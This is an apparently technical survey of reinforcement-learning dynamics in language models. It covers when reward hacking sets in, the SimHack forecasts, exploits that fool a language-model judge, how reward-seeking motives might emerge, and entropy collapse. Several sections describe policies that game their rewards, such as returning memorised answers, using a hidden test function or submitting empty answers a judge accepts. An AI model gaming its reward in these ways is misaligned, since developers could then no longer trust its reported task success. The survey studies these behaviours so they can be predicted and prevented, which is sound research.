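When a behaviour earns 0 and everything else earns 1, its log-odds fall as fast as they would rise if the rewards were swapped, so the decline slows as the behaviour gets rarer. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 9,000 steps under the plain gradient and about 435 under the square-root rule. Training penalises a behaviour only when the policy samples it, so an unwanted behaviour can remain at a low rate for a very long time and then grow if a later change to the reward favours it.

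### How one good behaviour crowds out another

Most tasks have more than one rewarded solution. In a LessWrong post, the research group Geodesic analyses a policy with three possible actions. Two earn the same high reward and the third earns less. The policy is a softmax over three scores, and each score changes by the action's probability times its advantage. Because the two good actions always have the same advantage, the more probable one gets the larger increase, which makes it more probable still. Geodesic proves that the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing for as long as training follows the exact gradient.

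Suppose solution A starts at 2% and solution B at 1%, both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. By the time half of all rollouts succeed, A is about six times as common as B. At 90% success, the ratio is about 16, and at 99% it is about 50. The probability of B climbs from 1% to about 7% and then falls to 2%, although B earned the full reward every time. A developer who tracked only B might wrongly conclude from the decline that the reward had started to penalise B.

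GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies both increases by the same number, so it changes how quickly A takes over but not the path the probabilities follow. A natural gradient would add equal amounts to both scores and keep the ratio at two to one. Crowding out therefore happens because a common behaviour gets extra reinforcement from being sampled more often, not because the reward requires it.

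Chance also affects which behaviour a run favours. In another simulation, Geodesic trained on finite samples using RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The two good actions were equally likely at the start of every run, but individual runs drifted towards one or the other depending on what they happened to sample in the first few steps. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced this variation. If language models behave similarly, two runs from the same checkpoint can end up favouring different behaviours, so a behaviour's rate in one run is weak evidence of its rate in the next.

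*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found a similar bias in a small neural network trained with GRPO for 200 steps. GRPO mostly reinforced correct solutions that were already likely. On easy problems, this did no visible harm, and pass@k rose for every k from 1 to 32. On hard problems, pass@32 fell during training, as it had in the paper's main experiments, and ended near chance at one difficulty setting. With an added "unlikeliness reward", which favours correct solutions that have low probability under the policy, the bias largely disappeared and pass@32 improved considerably. Because the decline went away with the bias, this is good evidence that the bias caused it, at least in the toy setting.

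Language models can narrow in the same way. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to propose research ideas, with a reward based on running them. In one environment, where the task was to improve the training of a small language model, two proposals made up 51 of 128 sampled ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by epoch 68. One was to swap one normalisation layer for another, and the other was to average the model's weights over successive checkpoints. The two proposals were common from the outset, as crowding out would require. But they were also simple to implement, and complex ideas ran successfully less often, so the two may also have received a higher average reward. The counts alone can't separate the effect of their initial frequency from the effect of a higher reward.

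The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a theoretical analysis by Yao and colleagues in which this effect occurs early in training. In the first of two stages, the policy overwhelmingly samples tokens it has already explored, which are not necessarily the best ones.

### When the better-paid behaviour starts out rare

When two behaviours earn different average rewards, the growth rule gains a third factor, the gap between those rewards. Under the plain gradient, the change in log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p) times this gap. A small gap therefore slows the change, and a behaviour that starts out much more probable can stay ahead for a long time even if its average reward is lower.

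Geodesic uses this to model reward hacking. A model can attempt a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the reward, which always works. If the two are equally likely at the start, the policy learns the hack. If the hack is much rarer at the start, the policy learns the faithful solution first, and the run looks safe for a while. But the hack still earns 0.2 more reward on average, so with the exact gradient it always takes over eventually. In the finite-sample version, some runs learned the hack because they happened to sample it early, when they would otherwise have stayed faithful throughout training.

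The growth rule gives an estimate of how long "eventually" is. Suppose the policy has settled on faithful attempts but still hacks in 1% of rollouts. With a reward gap of 0.2, each stretch takes five times as long as in the first example, so under the plain gradient the hack needs about 5,400 steps to reach 50%. Over about the first 4,700 steps, the hack rate rises from 1% to 10%, and average reward rises only from 0.802 to 0.82. A developer would reasonably think the run had converged. Training the same starting model for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would have a different outcome.

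The single-task model omits the fact that GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt. The 80% average could come from solving every prompt four times out of five, or from always solving 80% of the prompts and never solving the rest. In the second case, hacking earns no more than faithful rollouts on the solvable prompts, because those rollouts already earn 1. On the other prompts, only hacking earns any reward, and the gap between hacking and faithful rollouts is 1 instead of 0.2. All of the pressure towards hacking would then come from the unsolvable prompts. A developer could test for this by measuring the hack rate separately on prompts of different difficulty.

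Geodesic extends the model to motives, which the reward doesn't measure. In this version, the policy chooses among three patterns of internal reasoning. One mostly fails. The other two complete the training task equally often, but only one of them also leads to good behaviour outside training. These two earn the same reward, so whichever starts out more common takes over, as A did over B. Runs with different starting mixtures had identical success curves during training but behaved differently afterwards. Rates measured on training prompts could distinguish these runs only if the motive left some trace in the text. Geodesic cites one experiment, by Barzdukas and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on language models had a similar result, but the researchers had deliberately built the mixture of motives into the models first. Geodesic presents its own simulations as aids to intuition,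 not as proof that large language models learn this way.

*Physics of RL*, also on LessWrong, asks when a model becomes a reward-seeker, meaning that it habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly. Its toy model classifies every rollout as reward-seeking or not:

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

p is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, S is the average reward of such rollouts, and L is the average reward of all others. L stands for local skill, meaning habits that work in one environment but may be useless in another. All three change during training, at different speeds.

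If p follows the gradient, its log-odds change in proportion to p(1 − p)(S − L), the same rule as for the hack, but here the gap S − L can close. When reward-seeking is rare, nearly all rollouts exercise the local skill, so L can improve quickly while p barely moves. If L reaches S before p has risen much, p stops rising and reward-seeking stays rare.

Training on more environments can favour reward-seeking over local skills, which are useful only in one environment. Suppose that reward-seeking transfers fully between environments and local skills don't transfer at all. With 100 similar environments, the push on reward-seeking is then about 100 times as strong, while each local skill improves no faster than before. In the post's simulations, more environments could offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and this trade-off was nearly a straight line on log-log axes. These results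 led to the post's hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

The result depends on strong assumptions: every rollout is either reward-seeking or not, a single number describes the tendency, effects from different environments add up, and learning local skills does not improve reward-seeking skill. The assumption about transfer matters most. Abilities such as arithmetic also carry over between environments without any thought of reward, and if they improve L everywhere at once, extra environments help L as well as reward-seeking. The post advises against taking the details seriously until experiments support them. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates the model for motivations in general and also urges humility about how well anyone can currently predict the effect of training changes that target motivations.

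### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Toy models start from assumed pressures on a behaviour, so a developer who wants to apply them to a real run has to measure those pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Its authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework empirically across several training pipelines and models.

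Arguments about whether training will make a model deceptive or reward-seeking have mostly been qualitative, and people with different intuitions have had few ways to settle their disagreements. If researchers measure how strongly training pushes a behaviour's probability up or down, an error in their measurement can show up within the next hundred training steps. If Apollo Research can identify what makes a misaligned trait more common, developers could also change that part of the training instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

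One simple measure of the pressure on a behaviour is its rate multiplied by the average advantage of the rollouts that show it. This can be calculated from ordinary training data, without that framework. If 5% of rollouts show the behaviour and their average advantage is +0.4, the pressure is 0.02. In the two-option example, the average advantage before normalisation is 1 − p, so the pressure is p(1 − p), which is the plain growth rule. A positive value means that direct reinforcement favours the behaviour, even while its rate still looks flat.

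A behaviour can become more probable without causing the reward. If careful rollouts earn more reward and also tend to be polite, politeness has a positive average advantage and can grow along with care. Using raw reward instead of advantage to predict this growth would give false alarms. For example, if the policy is polite mainly on easy prompts, where 90% of rollouts succeed with or without politeness, polite rollouts earn more than the batch average but no more than other rollouts for the same prompt. GRPO compares rollouts only within the same prompt, so it does not reinforce politeness in this case.

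This product also includes only each rollout's effect on its own probability. In a neural network, an update on one text changes the probability of others too, which can be enough to reverse the direction in which the behaviour's probability moves.

### How a rewarded answer can lose probability

Deng, Ren and colleagues tested this with single updates to three small models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model wrote eight solutions to each of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. For each remaining problem, they made one GRPO update on that problem alone, measured how much the log-probability of the correct solutions changed, and reset the model before the next problem.

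Every correct solution had a positive advantage, yet the probability of many rose very little. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probability of correct solutions fell on a substantial share of problems. Deng, Ren and colleagues use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" when a correct answer's probability falls or barely rises after training that rewards it.

To find the cause, they repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero, so that the model learned only from its correct solutions. The probability of those solutions then rose much more, and for many problems the gain was several times as large. Updates against the wrong solutions had been limiting the increase. This effect was strongest when the wrong solutions were nearly right, such as one with mostly sound reasoning but a wrong result, and another with the correct answer in the wrong format.

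A correct solution can become less probable during training partly because it shares steps with wrong ones. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, each with an advantage of +1, and four are wrong, each with −1. One correct and three wrong rollouts open with the same line of algebra, while the other four use a different approach. The shared opening gets +1 once and −1 three times, a total of −2, so the update makes it less likely. The update also makes the later steps of the correct solution more likely, but the drop in the opening's probability can outweigh that gain.

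The fall in this example is reasonable, because the algebra led to a correct answer one time in four and the other approach three times in four, so moving probability to the other approach raises the success rate. The log-probability of a reference text can therefore fall during a successful run because the model changes its approach, as well as because it changes its wording.

The more troubling part comes from similarity between texts that have no tokens in common. At each position, the model computes its next-token scores from an internal vector, the hidden embedding. If two positions have similar embeddings, an update at one also moves the scores at the other. Deng, Ren and colleagues derive the drag that a token in a wrong solution exerts on a correct one:

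drag = sum over tokens in the correct solution of (similarity of prediction errors × inner product of embeddings)

The prediction error is the difference between the token that appears in the text and the probabilities the model gave. The drag is large when the wrong solution resembles the correct one in both respects, which fits the near misses in the experiment. The derivation assumes training can move each embedding freely and ignores clipping, so it explains the direction of the effect better than it could predict the effect's size in a full training run.

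GRPO's normalisation gives a lone near miss a large weight. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one has +0.38. Even if the wrong one failed because of its formatting, it gets seven times the weight of any one success.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that alternate between writing and using search tools. It identifies a further cause, the low probability of a wrong response. Updates on unlikely tokens change the scores more, so penalising a rare mistake can lower the probability of similar correct responses more than penalising a common one.

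Ignoring wrong answers isn't a good solution. When Deng, Ren and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model only on its correct solutions, average performance was 1.3% lower than with standard GRPO. For some problems, the correct solutions even rose less in probability than with GRPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains this effect as the result of opposing forces from different tokens. It also finds that wrong answers hinder the learning of correct ones but may help exploration, and recommends judging the influence of each token in a wrong answer separately.

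Deng, Ren and colleagues' method compares each token in a wrong solution with the correct solutions in the same group, then reduces the penalty on tokens where it would most lower the probability of the correct solutions. Many of these tokens belonged to valid reasoning steps. The method outperformed standard GRPO on mathematics benchmarks for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether the effect matters as much in far larger models, whose embeddings may separate a correct step from a nearly correct one more clearly.

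## What early behaviour rates predict about later training

Because a behaviour's growth depends on how common it already is, its rate before training should help predict when it will take over. Most of the evidence comes from reward hacking, since researchers can plant a known loophole and count how often a policy uses it. The initial rate predicts the timing well when nothing else differs between runs, but if the training settings or competing behaviours also differ, the behaviour can take over later in a run where it started at a higher rate.

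### When only the initial rate differs

Jessica Li's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) nearly isolates the effect of a behaviour's initial rate. Li trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for including one word that the prompt never mentioned. The word varied between runs, while the starting model and training settings stayed the same.

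| Rewarded word | Share of outputs with the word before training | Steps until half of outputs had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

The rarer the word, the longer it took. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" and took about four times as long. Under the idealised growth rules, it would have taken about 20 times as long with the plain gradient and about six times as long with the square-root rule. However, the lowest rates are rough estimates. All six shares match whole counts out of 640, which suggests that "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" appeared only once, twice and three times in the initial sample.

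Li concludes that rarity only delays a hack and never rules it out. The evidence doesn't establish this for much rarer hacks, because even the rarest word appeared in about one output in 600. A run of 100 steps with 128 outputs each produces 12,800 outputs, so a hack with a probability of one in a million per output has only a 1.3% chance of appearing during the run.

Luck also matters more for rare behaviours. GRPO can't start learning until a group contains both a success and a failure, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, for a single prompt with two possible responses, that the number of groups this takes is random. If the rewarded response has probability 0.001 and each group contains 16 rollouts, it takes 63 groups on average to get the first mixed one, but about one run in ten gets it within seven and another one in ten needs more than 140. With 64 rollouts per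 group, the average drops to 16 groups.

### How the rest of the recipe shifts onset

In a second set of experiments, Li kept "silver" as the rewarded word and changed how the visible task was scored. The model had to write a short text that met several explicit rules, such as using no commas. When it had to pass every rule to earn any task reward, it almost never did, and "silver" reached half of the outputs after 38 steps. Reaching half took 47 steps when the only active rule was one that the model always passed, and 58 and 77 steps in the two versions where the task score could improve gradually. If all rollouts get the same task score, their rewards differ only by whether they contain the hidden word, so that word determines the advantages.

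The largest experiment on this question comes from SimHack, by Deng and colleagues. They ran GRPO 325 times on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 recipes, which differed in the model, the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem, the learning rate and other settings. In 305 runs, the loophole was the hidden test function described earlier, and in the other 20 it was the visible example tests. Together, the runs produced more than 19 million rollouts and used about 9,000 GPU-hours.

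Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. A policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Even from the same starting policy, onset varied with the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate. It also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe. Onset tended to come earlier with more rollouts per problem, probably because a rare hack has more chances to appear and earn a reward.

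Putting easy problems first, which is often done to improve learning, also led to early hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in the run. Correct solutions to those problems are rare, so they compete little with the hack once the policy has found it.

Deng and colleagues cite Li's finding that initial frequency is informative, and their own result is compatible with it. Li's forest experiment compared words using one recipe and one starting model, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes in an environment where a correct solution earns as much as a hack. Li's "silver" runs agree with the SimHack result, since onset varied by a factor of two although the rewarded word stayed the same. This fits the growth rules, in which growth depends on the reward gap as well as the rate.

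### Combining the rate with the reward

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests how much the reward adds to the forecast. Its policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered mathematics problems for a language-model judge. Some judges accepted empty answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 such patterns at controlled rates. They then calculated each pattern's exposure:

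exposure = responses per training step × initial rate of the pattern × share of problems on which the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, which means it is rewarded about six times per step at the start of training.

Exploitation took off in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The pattern with the highest initial rate took off first in only two of those runs, and the pattern that the judge accepted most often did so in six. Exposure also correctly predicted which pattern would take off first in six later runs, for which the researchers had recorded their predictions in advance.

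The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so halving the exposure about doubled the wait. This relationship is steeper than the one in Li's forest stories. A plausible reason is that most of the variation in reward here came from ordinary answers to the problems. The standard deviation in GRPO's formula then stays about the same however rare the exploit is, so rare exploits get no extra weight. A relationship between initial rate and onset that fits one environment may therefore not fit another.

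Exploitation never rose sharply on easy problems, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all responses on hard problems and over 60% on easy ones, so an exploit that works half the time does better than the average response on a hard problem but worse than average on an easy one. Multiplying a pattern's initial rate by its expected advantage gives a score that accounts for this. The score separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. It is the same kind of product as the measure of pressure in the previous section, but is calculated before training instead of during it.

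Two things limit these results. The researchers had to plant the patterns, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy contained any of them. Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first one.

### Simulating a run before training

SimHack simulates the whole training recipe, including its problem order, rollout numbers and learning rate, to predict when hacking will start. It tracks only the probabilities of correct, hacking and other outputs for each problem, without running a language model.

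1. The starting policy writes many rollouts for every problem, 1,024 each in the main environment. Their labels give the initial probabilities.
2. For each training step, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws random counts of the three outcomes. If a problem's probabilities are 0.30 correct, 0.02 hacking and 0.68 other, a group of 16 has a 72% chance of containing no hack.
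3. It gives each drawn outcome an advantage relative to its group, as GRPO would, and uses these advantages to update the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the batch.
4. It repeats this until the end of the recipe, then starts again with new random draws. After 100 simulated runs, it has a distribution of onset steps.

The update works on log-odds relative to the "other" category. For each problem, Δ is the amount by which training has so far moved the log-odds of a correct solution, with a second value for a hack. Leaving out a term that smooths changes over several steps, the rule is:

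new Δ = (1 + ηA) × Δ + ηb

Here η follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens the changes made so far, and b adds a new change. Both A and b depend on the outcomes drawn in that step. To calculate them, SimHack gives each problem two short lists of numbers. One represents how strongly the problem's rollouts affect other problems, and the other represents how strongly the problem responds to rollouts on other problems. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore raise the probability of hacking on a similar one.

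SimHack fits these numbers to reference runs, which are real training runs in the same environment, to best predict the shares of correct, hacking and other rollouts at each recorded step. The fitted b values also show which problems do most to spread hacking. The highest-ranked problem is a puzzle about colouring a grid, and its example rollout returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else.

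### How accurate the forecasts are

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe, and used it to predict onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. They had also trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. As a comparison, they used five of each recipe's ten runs to predict the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

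| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error in median onset (lower is better) | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulation can beat real runs of the same recipe because onset varies so much by chance that the median of five runs is noisy, while SimHack takes its median from 100 simulated runs. The median of 10 or 20 real runs would have been a harder baseline to beat.

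Both methods have zero error on one recipe, which uses a lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset if hacking never becomes dominant in a run, so it probably never did in either the real or the simulated runs for this recipe. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method. SimHack's lead is about the same size as when the recipe is included, but it is based on only seven recipes.

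The 20th percentile may matter more to a developer than the median, because 80% of runs reach that step without hacking becoming dominant. For this percentile, SimHack was hardly better than five real runs.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of problems. They designed several orders meant to delay hacking and ran the four that looked best in simulation. Onset came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last. Before onset, the rate of correct solutions without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The comparison left out the designs that did worse in simulation, so some of the delay may come from how the researchers designed the orders rather than from using SimHack to select among them.

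The forecasts save compute only for a developer who wants to compare many recipes. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. But measuring the initial probabilities took about a million rollouts, roughly as many as 20 average runs of that model generate, though these rollouts didn't require updating the model.

SimHack also needs a detector for the hack, and reference runs on the same problems with the same loophole. A hack nobody anticipated would be counted as "other" or even "correct", so the forecast would miss it. It is also unclear whether the results apply to other models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, in fine-tuning experiments, hacking spread from one coding problem to others much more readily in OpenAI's gpt-oss models than in Qwen3 models. SimHack relies on its reference runs to capture this kind of spread,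 and both of its models were small Qwen3 models.

### Hacking rates during training

A low rate partway through a run can be as hard to interpret as a low initial rate. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three known flaws. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of solutions, which passed the flawed tests but failed the task. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what flaw it exploited. The probe score is the share of solutions for which other language models rated all three answers highly.

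Among checkpoints that hacked in less than 5% of rollouts, the average hacking rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low probe scores and 37% for those with high scores. Checkpoints that started at 15% to 30% but had low scores averaged 25% after the same interval. A prediction based on the current rate alone would have wrongly placed them above the high-scoring checkpoints that started below 5%. The comparison covers 200 checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints from one run are similar, so there are far fewer independent cases.

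The history of a run also matters. At step 180, when the hacking rate was about 40%, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. The rate fell to 3%, but the probe score hardly changed. When they brought the flawed tests back after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The growth rules could explain part of the difference, because the original policy hacked in far fewer than 3% of rollouts. Either way, the low rate after retraining did not mean that hacking would stay rare.

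### Initial success rates and what a model learns

For wanted behaviours, the clearest difference in learning is between problems the model sometimes solves at the start of training and problems it never solves. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods on a graph-search task. When the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, all four methods learned the task. On a harder version where the model never sampled a correct answer, all four failed, even though two of them trained for about five times as long.

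Among problems that a model can sometimes solve, performance tends to improve more on the easier ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that training on a mixture of problems improved performance most on the easy ones and only slightly on the hard ones. They also tested this in a small image classifier, where they could control how often each class appeared in training before reinforcement learning. The more unequal these frequencies were, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare classes.

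A low success rate is still a poor reason to give up on a task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model first with partial credit for each test passed, then with a reward only for passing all of them. The share of programs that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved nearly every problem in the family. Training with the all-or-nothing reward from the start had failed.

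Researchers disagree on how often training solves problems that the original model never does, partly because the answer depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting points and counted a problem as unsolved if the model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. By this standard, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions.

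Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tested each problem with 256 attempts. A noticeable share of initially unsolved problems became solvable early in training, but a larger number of solvable problems stopped being solved. Luck may explain some of these changes, since a model with a constant 0.5% success rate on a problem has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

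The success rate on an individual problem can also both rise and fall during a run. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) followed 1,495 problems, whose average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. On 53% of them, the rate reversed direction at least once by 12.5 percentage points or more. Some of these reversals are probably sampling noise, since only 5% of problems had a reversal of at least 25 points.

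Whether a model learns a problem also depends on the other problems in the training mixture. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Shorter multiplications became learnable first and then helped with longer ones. When the mixture left large gaps between lengths, the models made no progress on long multiplications for long periods, and on some they never improved. A model can therefore start with the same success rate on a hard problem in two mixtures but learn it in only one.

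A model's average accuracy before reinforcement learning only moderately predicts its accuracy afterwards. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on worked solutions in different ways and then applied reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama models, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. Fine-tuning for more epochs on the same solutions often raised initial accuracy but left less room for improvement, and sometimes led to a worse final model. Pass@k at a large k and loss on held-out solutions were better predictors. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it. At the same average accuracy, a higher pass@k means that successes are spread over more problems, which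 gives GRPO more groups to learn from.

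## Why training lowers entropy

Reinforcement learning usually lowers token entropy because it tends to raise the probability of tokens that were already likely under the policy. But rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy, and so does penalising a likely one. A short calculation shows how each kind of update changes entropy and why the net effect is usually a decrease.

### From logits to entropy

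Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose an update changes the logit of each token j at one position by a small amount dⱼ. The effect on entropy follows in three steps:

1. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. The change in pⱼ is about pⱼ × (dⱼ − d̄), where d̄ is the average logit change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.
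2. Entropy is −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ. Small changes in the probabilities change it by about −Σ ln pⱼ × (change in pⱼ). The derivative has one more term, but it cancels because the probability changes sum to zero.
3. Substituting the change in pⱼ gives −Σ pⱼ × ln pⱼ × (dⱼ − d̄), which is minus the covariance of the log-probabilities and the logit changes:

change in H ≈ −Cov(ln p, d)

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to explain why entropy falls in RLVR, building on an earlier analysis by Jiacai Liu. The covariance is positive when the likelier tokens get the larger logit increases. Probability then moves from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and the distribution sharpens. If the unlikely tokens get the larger increases, the covariance is negative and the distribution flattens.

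### The threshold between raising and lowering entropy

The rule becomes simpler when only one logit changes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that changing the logit of a token with probability p by a small amount d gives

change in H ≈ −d × p × (H + ln p)

The bracket is positive if p is above exp(−H) and negative if p is below it. Raising a token's logit therefore lowers entropy if the token's probability is above this threshold and raises entropy if it is below. Lowering the logit does the reverse.

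The threshold has a simple meaning. A distribution with entropy H is as uncertain as an even choice among exp(H) tokens, and in such a choice each token would have probability exp(−H). For the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, entropy is 0.80 nats. That is equivalent to an even choice among 2.23 tokens, so the threshold is 1/2.23, or 0.45. Only the 0.7 token is above it. Changing one logit by 0.5 has these effects:

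| Probability of the token | Entropy after adding 0.5 to its logit | Entropy after subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The approximate formula predicts 0.65 for the top-left entry and 0.88 for the one below it, so it works quite well even for a change this large.

Penalising unlikely mistakes can therefore sharpen a distribution too. When an update lowers the logit of the 0.2 token, the probability it loses goes to the other two tokens in proportion to what they already have, so the 0.7 token receives seven eighths of it, even if that token was not rewarded.

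A token can cross the threshold during training. If training keeps adding 0.5 to the logit of a token that starts at probability 0.2, entropy rises for the first two additions, peaks at about 0.90 nats when the token's probability is about 0.41, and falls from the third addition on. A rewarded behaviour that starts out rare can therefore raise entropy as it becomes more common, then lower it once it dominates. Entropy usually declines over a long run partly because successful training makes some continuations likely, and every further reward for them then sharpens the distribution.

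### What one GRPO update does

A real update changes more than one logit. If the system samples a token with probability p, the policy gradient raises its logit by α × (1 − p) and lowers every other token's logit by α times that token's own probability. Here α is the learning rate times the advantage, so a negative advantage reverses all the changes. Because the likeliest of the other tokens loses most, this adds a correction to the formula. Wang, Xie and colleagues define a score S = p × (H + ln p) for each token and derive

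change in H ≈ −α × (S − S̄)

where S̄ is the average score at that position, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derive the same formula and show that S̄ is never negative.

Rewarding a token whose probability is below the threshold exp(−H) therefore always raises entropy, as long as the step is small, but rewarding a token above it doesn't always lower entropy. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.39. The 0.4 token is just above it, but its score of 0.01 is below the average score of 0.05. Rewarding this token raises entropy slightly, because the update also lowers the probability of the 0.5 token.

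In the example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, rewarding the 0.7 token lowers entropy by 0.14α. Rewarding the 0.2 token raises it by 0.33α, and rewarding the 0.1 token raises it by 0.32α. The ratio between the effects is much larger where the policy is nearly certain. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, rewarding the likely one lowers entropy by about 0.0009α, and rewarding the unlikely one raises it by 0.09α, a hundred times as much. Most tokens in a rollout therefore hardly affect entropy. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects during training and found that a small fraction of updates accounted for a large share of the total effect.

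The policy samples likely tokens more often, so more updates lower entropy than raise it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why entropy falls more easily than it rises, but the number of updates isn't enough to explain a decline. In the example, the policy samples the 0.7 token 70% of the time, which lowers entropy by an average of 0.7 × 0.14α, or about 0.10α. Sampling the other two tokens raises it by an average of 0.2 × 0.33α + 0.1 × 0.32α, which is also about 0.10α. Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that these average decreases and increases cancel for every distribution, provided the policy being trained produced the samples. If every sampled token got the same advantage, entropy would on average not change, to a first approximation.

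A steady decline therefore requires likely tokens to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. Suppose rollouts continuing from the token with probability 0.7 succeed 80% of the time, and those from either of the other two succeed 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.68, so the likely token has an average advantage of +0.12 before normalisation and the others have −0.28. The expected change in entropy is −0.039 times the learning rate. About 70% of this decrease comes from penalising the two unlikely tokens and the rest from rewarding the likely one. If the success rates were swapped, entropy would rise by the same amount.

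Likely tokens seem to have higher advantages in practice. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was high early in training, then declined but stayed mostly positive. They take the high early values as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning its preferred answers tend to be correct. Wang, Xie and colleagues tracked a similar covariance, between advantages and S − S̄, and also found that the effects that lower entropy were larger than those that raise it. They attribute this to "safe" responses being correct more often than exploratory ones.

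Training also strengthens this link, because a solution that earns reward becomes more likely and keeps a positive advantage as long as other rollouts for the same prompt fail. The link should be weakest, or even reversed, on problems where the model's most likely approach is wrong. On those problems, learning the right approach initially raises entropy.

### Three tests of the covariance rule

Researchers who compared the covariance rule with real training runs got very different results from one another, mainly because they used different quantities for d, the change in the logits.

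Cui and colleagues report that the covariance and the measured entropy differences "matched exactly". Their version of the rule replaces the logit changes with advantages, which are proportional to them under an idealised policy gradient. This makes the test demanding, because it covers every step from reward to logits to entropy. But the rule is an approximation, so "exactly" is a strong claim. A covariance with advantages also has to be multiplied by a step size before it can equal a change in entropy, so the match is better evidence about the shape of the two curves than about their size.

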